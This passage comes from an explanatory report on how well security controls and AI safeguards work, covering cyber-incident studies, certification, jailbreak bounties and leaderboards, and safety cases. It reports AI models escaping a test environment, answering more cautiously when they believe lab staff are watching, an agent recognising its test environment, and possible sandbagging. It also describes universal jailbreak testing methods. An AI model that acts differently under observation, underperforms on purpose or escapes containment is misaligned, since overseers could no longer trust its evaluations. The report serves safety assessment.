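Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), tried to avoid the selection problem by using a compulsory survey, which Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics sent to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees. The 2,020 firms that responded reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of security directives the government had issued in 2017.

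The method relies on an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a firm's chance of an incident only by changing how many controls the firm has. The instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directives, and 384 of the 993 firms said they had. These firms probably adopted their controls before the period in which the survey counted incidents, so the controls were less likely to be a reaction to those incidents.

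The calculation has two steps. After adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet, firms that had implemented the directives were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six of the survey's "basic" controls, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software. The published estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the controls explain that whole difference, having all six lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or about 38 percentage points. The instrument reverses the sign of the result:

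| Change in a firm's controls | Effect on chance of an incident, plain regression | Effect with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Has all six basic controls | +9.5 percentage points | −37.9 percentage points |
| Each extra control out of 20 | +2.3 percentage points | −4.7 percentage points |

Gandal and colleagues estimate that the six controls cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues and use cloud services and e-commerce.

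This is some of the best evidence available that controls work, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The p-value is 0.09, and the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The estimated 38-point reduction also can't apply to every firm. For a small firm with few of the risk factors, the model starts from about a 26% chance of a breach, and subtracting 38 points would make it negative.

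The instrument is open to doubt. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the directives as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only through the controls the survey counted. But a vigilant firm probably also patches faster and follows up more alerts, and the survey's yes-or-no questions would miss much of that. Some of the 38 points may therefore come from how carefully firms ran their controls, which would fit Woods and Seymour's conclusion. Gandal and colleagues raise a different worry, that some firms implemented the directives because of an incident, which would make the true effect larger than their estimate.

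The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents if the security team had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The result is therefore better evidence of how often firms have to deal with attacks than of how often attacks harm them.

### Insurance claims

Insurers and brokers know which clients lost money, so their records avoid that last difficulty. Marsh McLennan compares clients' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Incident planning ranked fifth among the controls, behind hardening, endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of attack), logging and monitoring, and staff training.

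Rehearsing the response to a break-in would not obviously prevent one, but Marsh suggests that planning encourages good habits and better controls elsewhere. It is at least as likely that careful firms both rehearse more and have fewer breaches, in which case a careless firm would gain much less than 13% by holding a few exercises. Woods and Seymour describe a similar case in which ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom less often than victims without it (69% against 81%), although MFA does not restore encrypted files. They suspect that MFA was a sign of a better-run firm.

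Marsh's figures on coverage are more useful to an auditor. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm that covers all its machines is about 27% less likely to have a breach than one that covers a quarter of them. By 2025, 91% of firms had the software, up from 82% in 2023, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), so simply having it no longer distinguishes many firms.

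All of these findings are correlations based on what firms report about themselves. Marsh also sells insurance broking and risk advice, so it gains when clients believe that its questionnaire identifies the right controls. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a client's risk. Yet Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, found that insurers still struggle to tell clients apart by risk, partly because they see so little of a client's internal security.

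### Does certification add anything?

The evidence so far covers controls that firms reported or researchers could detect, whether or not an auditor had checked them. Certified firms may have fewer breaches because the controls work, because careful firms are the ones that apply, or because the prospect of an assessment made them fix problems, and only the last is an effect of certification.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is the most promising source of evidence. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal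 Clark, said "we can now prove that it does" improve security. Clark also said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate.

The 92% figure doesn't prove that certification reduces claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government published the same day as that figure, instead cites 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy, based on data from 2022. That is 20 claims for every 100 among comparable uncertified firms, rather than 8. Comparing firms with the same policy is fairer, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because certified firms may have been more careful from the start.

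Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders rather than measuring breaches, because attacks may be infrequent and firms are reluctant to disclose them. Respondents rated how far they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, and average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, depending on the control. Taken literally, these scores mean that certification changed very little. But Pye Tait warns that firms may overestimate what they would have done, and one of its interviews supports the warning. A large employer had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and nobody would have been monitoring them without Cyber Essentials. Given Coalition's figures on unsupported software, certification may well have been worth the fee for that employer.

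The survey also reached many of its respondents through the bodies that sell the certificates, so it may have missed dissatisfied customers. And it gives little support to another of Clark's claims, that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to hold a certificate. Only 8% of respondents who answered that question had noticed a reduction, while 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell.

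National statistics can't show whether the scheme reduces breaches either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the government's praise for the scheme with record levels of cyberattacks, but also reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified. With so few certified, even a very effective scheme would barely affect the national total.

There is even less evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard described in the previous section, reduces breaches. Pye Tait found 53 organisations that held it but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which Gandal and colleagues cite, found mixed effects on technical security. Studies of share prices have had contradictory results. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact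 of information security investments*, found that prices did worse than expected after firms became compliant. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* reports the opposite, based on 111 announcements. Share prices reflect what investors expect a certificate to cost and earn, so these results would be weak evidence about breaches even if they agreed.

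A better test would compare firms that have the same controls but different degrees of outside checking. Cyber Essentials makes this possible, because its basic and Plus levels require the same controls but only Plus includes independent testing. By February 2024, about 31,300 organisations held the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus. An insurer could compare claims from organisations with and without Plus, adjusting for size and industry. Firms that choose Plus may still be more careful, so it would help to look separately at those that needed it to win a contract.

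### What a comparable study of AI would need

A study of whether AI safeguards reduce harm would first need a count of incidents. The obvious source is incident reporting, which a later section covers. The count has to include incidents at developers with weak safeguards, who may be the least likely to notice or report them. Otherwise, good monitoring will appear to cause incidents because developers who monitor well record more of them.

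A study of whether audited controls reduce breaches would also need a count of deployments. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how many similar tests companies ran without an escape. Researchers would have to agree on what to count. They might count conversations for a chatbot, tasks for a model working inside a company, and, for a safeguard that customers can switch off, the customers who left it on.

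Finally, developers would have to describe their controls in a common way. Recording only that a developer has a classifier would be about as uninformative as recording that a company has MFA. A useful record would give the share of traffic the classifier screens, the dates it ran and whether an outsider tested it. A yes-or-no record would show Anthropic's classifier as present throughout, despite its eleven-month gap. Dates also matter for the selection problem, because developers add safeguards after incidents and put the strongest ones on their most capable models. Unlike banks, developers can switch on a new monitor for a random half of their customers and compare the two halves before extending it to everyone.

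Such a study would still need a lot of data. Suppose that 2% of deployments have an incident each year and a safeguard halves that rate. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 deployments with the safeguard and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That may be feasible for common problems such as leaked customer data. It won't work for safeguards that stop an AI from helping someone build a biological weapon, where even one incident would be too many, so evidence for those safeguards has to come mainly from tests.

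## Testing AI safeguards and what a test result supports

In a safeguard test, people or programs try to make a protected AI model do something its safeguards should prevent. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around the safeguards, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A single harmful answer may give an attacker little information that they couldn't find in a library, but a universal jailbreak is much worse because it effectively gives them the model without safeguards.

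In February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, published a procedure for testing safeguards called *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Writing the requirement down first makes sense because a developer that starts with the tests can pick a requirement that its results happen to meet.

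### Turning a requirement into a test

AISI suggests that developers base safeguard requirements on their existing rules. If a developer's usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that its safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model's help. The developer then specifies which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. For example, the safeguards might have to stop someone with a biology degree, ordinary customer accounts and a month to spare. Stopping a well-funded group that can hire specialists is a different requirement and needs a much harder test.

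The description of the safeguards should also cover measures outside the model. AISI includes "access safeguards", which keep attackers from using the system at all, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other measures effective over time. A test that lets testers fail hundreds of times without losing their accounts leaves out such measures, so it may understate the protection a real attacker would face.

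Anthropic's tests in early 2025 are a well-documented example of the next step, gathering evidence. The company had developed "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need detailed help with many separate steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The classifiers therefore had to stop any one method from reliably getting detailed answers to most questions.

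To measure this, the team wrote ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a checklist of relevant details, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their method worked on.

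Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on testing, based on usage logs (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). None of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten questions, though nine contained one that got answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

The classifiers did well in that test, but the version under attack also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks everything would pass any test of this kind, so a result means little without the rate of false refusals. Anthropic then built a lighter version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version, which the bounty hunters had not attacked, cut the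 success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break a model protected by the new technique. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, in more than 300,000 chats, trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a method Anthropic judged universal, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

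Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier to beat than a real service. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. The company also didn't fix weaknesses in the classifiers as they appeared during the week. Both conditions help explain why the participants succeeded so quickly, but the classifiers had the weakness regardless.

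### Tests in 2025 and 2026

AISI wants developers to keep reassessing safeguards because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Anthropic moved its bug bounty to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers and counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

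| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

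The progress on cost and refusals is impressive. The production version refuses one query in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. It's less clear that this version is harder to break than the others. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries over about 1,736 hours, the lowest rate per query in the table. But at the first version's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the difference could be luck. The company also replaced half of the questions and raised the top prize between campaigns, so the rows aren't fully comparable.

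Outsiders can compare developers, which a company testing its own product usually doesn't do. (A later section covers the rules that protect outside testers.) For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. They made 1,000 attack variants by randomly combining 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester then put together another 500 by hand. To save money, the team first tried each variant on eight requests in each of five fields and continued only with those that worked on at least half. A variant counted as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of the fields.

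| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |

The gap between companies is far too large to be due to chance. Results also varied by field, and none of the random variants was a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. A developer that says its safeguards "held" should therefore say against which requests. AISI's testers have seen the same variation between fields. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's safeguards team, gives the example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

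### Why thousands of failed attempts prove so little

If testers make 3,000 attempts to break a safeguard and all fail, the zero-failure bound from the section on cybersecurity audits puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1% per attempt. That result alone does not support a claim that the safeguard blocks 99.9% of attacks.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

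1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. The testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success to show, with the same confidence, that someone making 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting through.

Even 58,000 would be enough only if attackers picked their attempts at random from the same collection as the testers. The bound works reasonably well for an auditor sampling account removals, because the audit doesn't affect the removals. But attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts usually improve.

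Expert testers also choose which variants to try. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the variants one expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An assessor who had seen only the random results would have underestimated that expert's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

Attackers share methods, so the rate at which a test finds jailbreaks doesn't predict how often later attacks will succeed. Anthropic's public demo produced one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chats, a rate of about 0.0003%. But for anyone who obtains that jailbreak, it might work nearly every time until the developer fixes the weakness.

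The bound has already failed in practice, in a case where the number of failed attempts was much less informative than who had made them. Testers in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 queries to the third version in the table above without finding a universal jailbreak. If those queries were a random sample, the bound would be about one success in 190,000 queries. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

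### What to check besides the score

In AISI's final step, the developer decides whether its evidence is sufficient and ideally asks outsiders to criticize its reasoning. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example, and the next section covers this kind of reasoning. Anyone who relies on the score first needs to know whether the test measured what it was supposed to.

A test result may not apply to the deployed system if the tested version was different. Anthropic's first bounty, for example, tested a prototype that was too strict to sell. Small differences matter too, because a safeguard includes the software that connects the classifier to the model. One report in that bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug in this software. The classifier had raised an alert, but the system didn't stop the answer immediately. Testing the classifier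 on its own would not have revealed the bug.

The assessor should therefore run the test through the product that customers use and record the model version, the filter settings and the dates. They can check the company's deployment logs for the same settings, and for periods when the filter wasn't running, like the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers. They should also be careful about extending the result to other products. Timm and colleagues sent their prompts directly to each model through its API, so their results may not apply to a model that browses the web or runs code, because such a model receives text from many other places.

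**Did the testers have enough skill and time?** Anthropic's demo would have ended with a perfect record if it had lasted five days instead of seven. Prizes also affect how hard people try. In the first bounty, an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to earn its reward, so testers had little reason to seek a more detailed one.

The choice of attacks also limits what a test result supports. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist ready-made attacks,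 but only weak evidence that they would resist a specialist who keeps adjusting the attack.

One useful check is to give the same testers a safeguard with known weaknesses. If they can't break it either, their failure to break the new safeguard is very little evidence that the new one is secure. FAR.AI's test included a similar check, since the attacks that failed against two models worked hundreds of times against the other two.

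A model may behave differently when someone tests it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that it had given leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. That would make a safeguard look stronger in a test than in ordinary use. The behaviour is harder to catch in newer models because they no longer mention the user's identity in their written reasoning, as older models sometimes did.

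Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An assessor can combine sampling with deliberate tests by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts, repeating them with different stated identities, and comparing the refusals with those in real traffic. These checks wouldn't reliably expose a model that is good at hiding that it behaves differently when observed, and Steinhardt says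 the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

**Is the grader accurate?** People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so a language model usually decides which ones count as harmful. In Anthropic's first bounty, the most successful testers mostly exploited weaknesses in this scoring, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation had been easier to beat than the classifiers being tested. The scoring errors made the classifiers look worse than they were, but a grader can also miss attacks that succeeded.

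FAR.AI checked its grader against human judgements of 600 responses. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They probably weren't spread evenly, since an older Grok model had ten universal jailbreaks for biology under the same rules. Still, the grader's misses make the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 less reassuring.

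The miss rate also comes entirely from the two models that were easy to break. The human reviewers read 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks, so nobody knows how often the grader would miss one from a well-protected model. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right given the size of the gaps. But an assessor who wants to rely on a result of zero jailbreaks should have people read a sample of the near misses.

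### If every safeguard can be broken

A sceptic could say that this checking makes little difference. As with penetration tests, a failed attack may only reflect the tester's lack of skill, and better testers tend to succeed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Davies expects attackers to keep improving as defenders do.

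This is a good argument against calling a safeguard unbreakable, but a weaker one against testing, because tests can also measure how much effort a break takes. Laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. It took about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, according to Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric".

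Time to break is a rough measure partly because it depends on what the testers already know. The team broke the first model in ten minutes because they tried a public attack they had used before. If someone published the new method, the seven-hour figure would drop just as sharply for the next person. The measure reflects the effort of whoever finds the jailbreak first, and later attackers may need almost none.

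FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of an attack as roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of variants an attacker tries before one works, times the number of attempts per variant. A sensible attacker saves money by trying each variant a few times and running the full set of about 100 attempts only on the promising ones. Without that shortcut, the typical cost per field rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the estimates are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting the cost of an attack.

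The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a minimum. Since no variant worked, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate the least an attacker would probably have to spend with this method. A larger test without a success would have given a higher minimum for the same safeguards. $14,200 would not deter a government or a wealthy terrorist group, and an adaptive attack might cost less.

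A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that had worked against older classifiers. Such a model would be a poor guide for a would-be weapon maker who can't recognise its mistakes. Relying on this loss of accuracy is risky, though, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

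The other measure is how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone reports it. For comparison, *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories about flaws in ordinary software from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to published fix was between 96 and 119 days.

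AI developers should be able to do much better, since their filters run on their own servers and customers don't have to install anything. Anthropic says it can quickly adapt its classifiers to new attacks, but it froze the classifiers for its demo, so the demo provided no evidence of this. To test the claim, an assessor could report a working jailbreak and retry it every day until it fails. They should also retry close variations. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, while the underlying technique often still works in a new form.

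How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks can matter as much as how hard the first one is to find. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak and three months of the model's help to finish a project. If the developer fixes each jailbreak within two days, the attacker would have to find about 45, which would take 1,800 hours. If fixes take 100 days, one jailbreak may be enough. This assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak as soon as the attacker starts using it, which is optimistic because attackers don't report what they find. Testers can measure how long detection takes by using a jailbreak from an ordinary account without telling the developer, and recording when, if ever, the developer reacts.

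## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a conclusion

An AI developer can pass every check described so far and still not know whether it should release its model. Its access reviews may run on time, its classifiers may refuse only one ordinary query in 2,000, and testers may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, but each of these results is about one control. Bengio and colleagues note that it is often uncertain how well such measures prevent harm, even when developers layer them. Passing more checks wouldn't settle the matter, because a list of working controls doesn't show that the remaining risk is small enough.

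A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The author writes down the conclusion, the reasons for thinking the evidence supports it, and the assumptions those reasons depend on. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step they reject.

### The parts of a case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Their cases have five kinds of parts:

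- A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "this model cannot help an amateur attack a power company".
- An argument explains why lower claims support a higher one. It may split a claim into parts that together cover it, or replace a claim about real life with a claim about a test that resembles real life.
- Evidence is what supports the lowest claims, for example test results, company records or expert opinion.
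- An assumption is something the argument needs but the author has not shown, such as that the parts really do cover the whole.
- A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or a step might fail.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations from 1992 have required offshore energy companies to produce them, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format.

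Aircraft engineers list the hazards, write requirements that deal with each one, and show that the finished system meets the requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft has crashed because the last step failed. Crashes happened because engineers had missed a hazard or written the wrong requirement. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop structured safety cases, think AI developers have trouble with both the first and last steps. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its hazards are hard to list, and it is hard to show that a learned model meets its requirements when nobody understands in detail how it works.

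### A small case about hacking

Goemans and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at AISI. Their template sets out an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm even without safeguards.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in its intended deployment. The developer splits this into one claim about conventional attacks, which experts already understand, and one about novel attacks. It can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for them and to revise the case or withdraw the model if they appear.

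For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The AI model helps this person find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The help counts as dangerous if it raises them to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should at least test the easiest dangerous scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

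Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. These are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The developer also needs to know how apprentices score without the model. Say that they solve 40% of the puzzles and the model solves 25%. (These two figures are invented.) The finished case then looks like this:

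| Step | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer would notice novel attacks in time, and would really withdraw a profitable model |
| Risk model | It cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level | The list includes the easiest dangerous scenarios |
| Proxy tasks | It cannot match an apprentice's score on the puzzles | Puzzle scores predict success against real infrastructure |
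| Result | It solved 25%, against 40% for apprentices | The evaluators got the best performance the model could give |

The developer designs the case from the main claim down, but a reader should check it from the evidence up. Feakins and colleagues found a weak point near the top, where evidence of monitoring is placed directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting them. They are right that this matters, because monitoring may show that a developer would notice a novel attack without showing that the model won't enable one.

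### How one false assumption defeats the case

The assumption in the table's last row is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators who test the model with only a plain prompt might miss what a hacker could get from it by connecting it to a browser and other tools, letting it run commands and retry after mistakes, and training it further on examples of successful attacks. Goemans and colleagues say that such additions can dramatically improve performance.

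If an outside team repeats the test with better tools and the model solves 45% of the puzzles, the original 25% is still an accurate record of the first test, but it no longer supports the claim that the model can't match an apprentice. The claim about the data analyst therefore loses its support, and so does the top claim. The developer also loses its reason for dismissing harder scenarios, which was that the model failed the easiest one. As a result, the developer no longer has an argument that the model is safe, but the new result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the puzzles may be easier than a real attack.

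Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving their methods until further work brings little gain, and that independent reviewers read the transcripts. They also recommend setting limits with a safety margin. A developer that had set its limit at 20% instead of 40% would have failed its first test and started looking for safeguards earlier.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of this. That is much harder to assume now that an AI agent has recognised one of AISI's test environments as a test.

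The whole inability argument has also become hard to make for the strongest models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own, the developer of a comparable model could hardly claim that the model can't help a data analyst.

One of Anthropic's own cases was weakened in this way. The company had rated the risk that its models would help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and then discovered the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised that rating, though no higher than "low".

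### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

When a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not increase the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold.

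The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause a large-scale disaster. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from these attempts as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all novices. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without it. The difference is the "uplift", the harm the model adds.

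Experts estimate a, D and f(t), as well as p(t) for a world without the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities help them estimate p(t) for the unprotected model. Safeguard tests then measure how much time an attacker loses to evading safeguards. Testers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get an answer to each one. The developer then adds the time it takes to get a new account after a ban, which is measured in a separate test. If a novice would need 30 days with the unprotected model to reach a given chance of success, and evasion takes another 20, they would need 50 days with the protected model.

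In an example with invented numbers, there are 20 attempts a year, and evading the safeguards takes as long as all the other work. A novice therefore gets only as far in three months with the protected model as in six weeks with the unprotected one.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Chance of success, no model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
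| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 1.66% | 0.62% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unprotected model adds about 0.31 successful attacks a year, or one every three years. The protected model adds about 0.10, or one every ten years. The developer multiplies the number of added attacks per year by the damage per attack and compares the result with its threshold.

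Safeguards can also fail after release, so the case includes a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to exploit their new access. Simulation is a good way to judge a response time, which would otherwise be a guess, but it doesn't help with harms that need only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave those as an open problem.

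The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic. The case depends on the safeguards staying in place throughout the deployment, but the evidence for this is mostly the developer's own written policies. Anthropic's classifier gap shows that such policies may guarantee little.

### False precision

Clymer and colleagues call their estimate a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. In the example above, if 20% of novices rather than 10% would persist for a year, and fewer would give up after a month, the protected model would add 0.18 attacks a year instead of 0.10. Nobody has good data on how persistent such people are. For several of the claims, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment".

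Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because they thought that connecting test scores to a number would suggest a rigour the field doesn't have. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Both positions are reasonable, and the numbers are probably most useful for comparisons, such as whether faster fixes would reduce risk more than stronger filters. An absolute figure like "one attack every ten years" deserves much less trust.

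Bloomfield and Rushby want every safety case to give two judgements: how safe the system is, and how sure the author is of that. Stating confidence separately helps because it can be much lower than confidence in each individual claim. For example, if a case needs ten independent claims to be true and its author is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A cautious reader who doesn't know how the doubts are related can add them up, which guarantees only that the chance is at least 50%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and they list probabilities as future work.

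### Confirmation bias and interested authors

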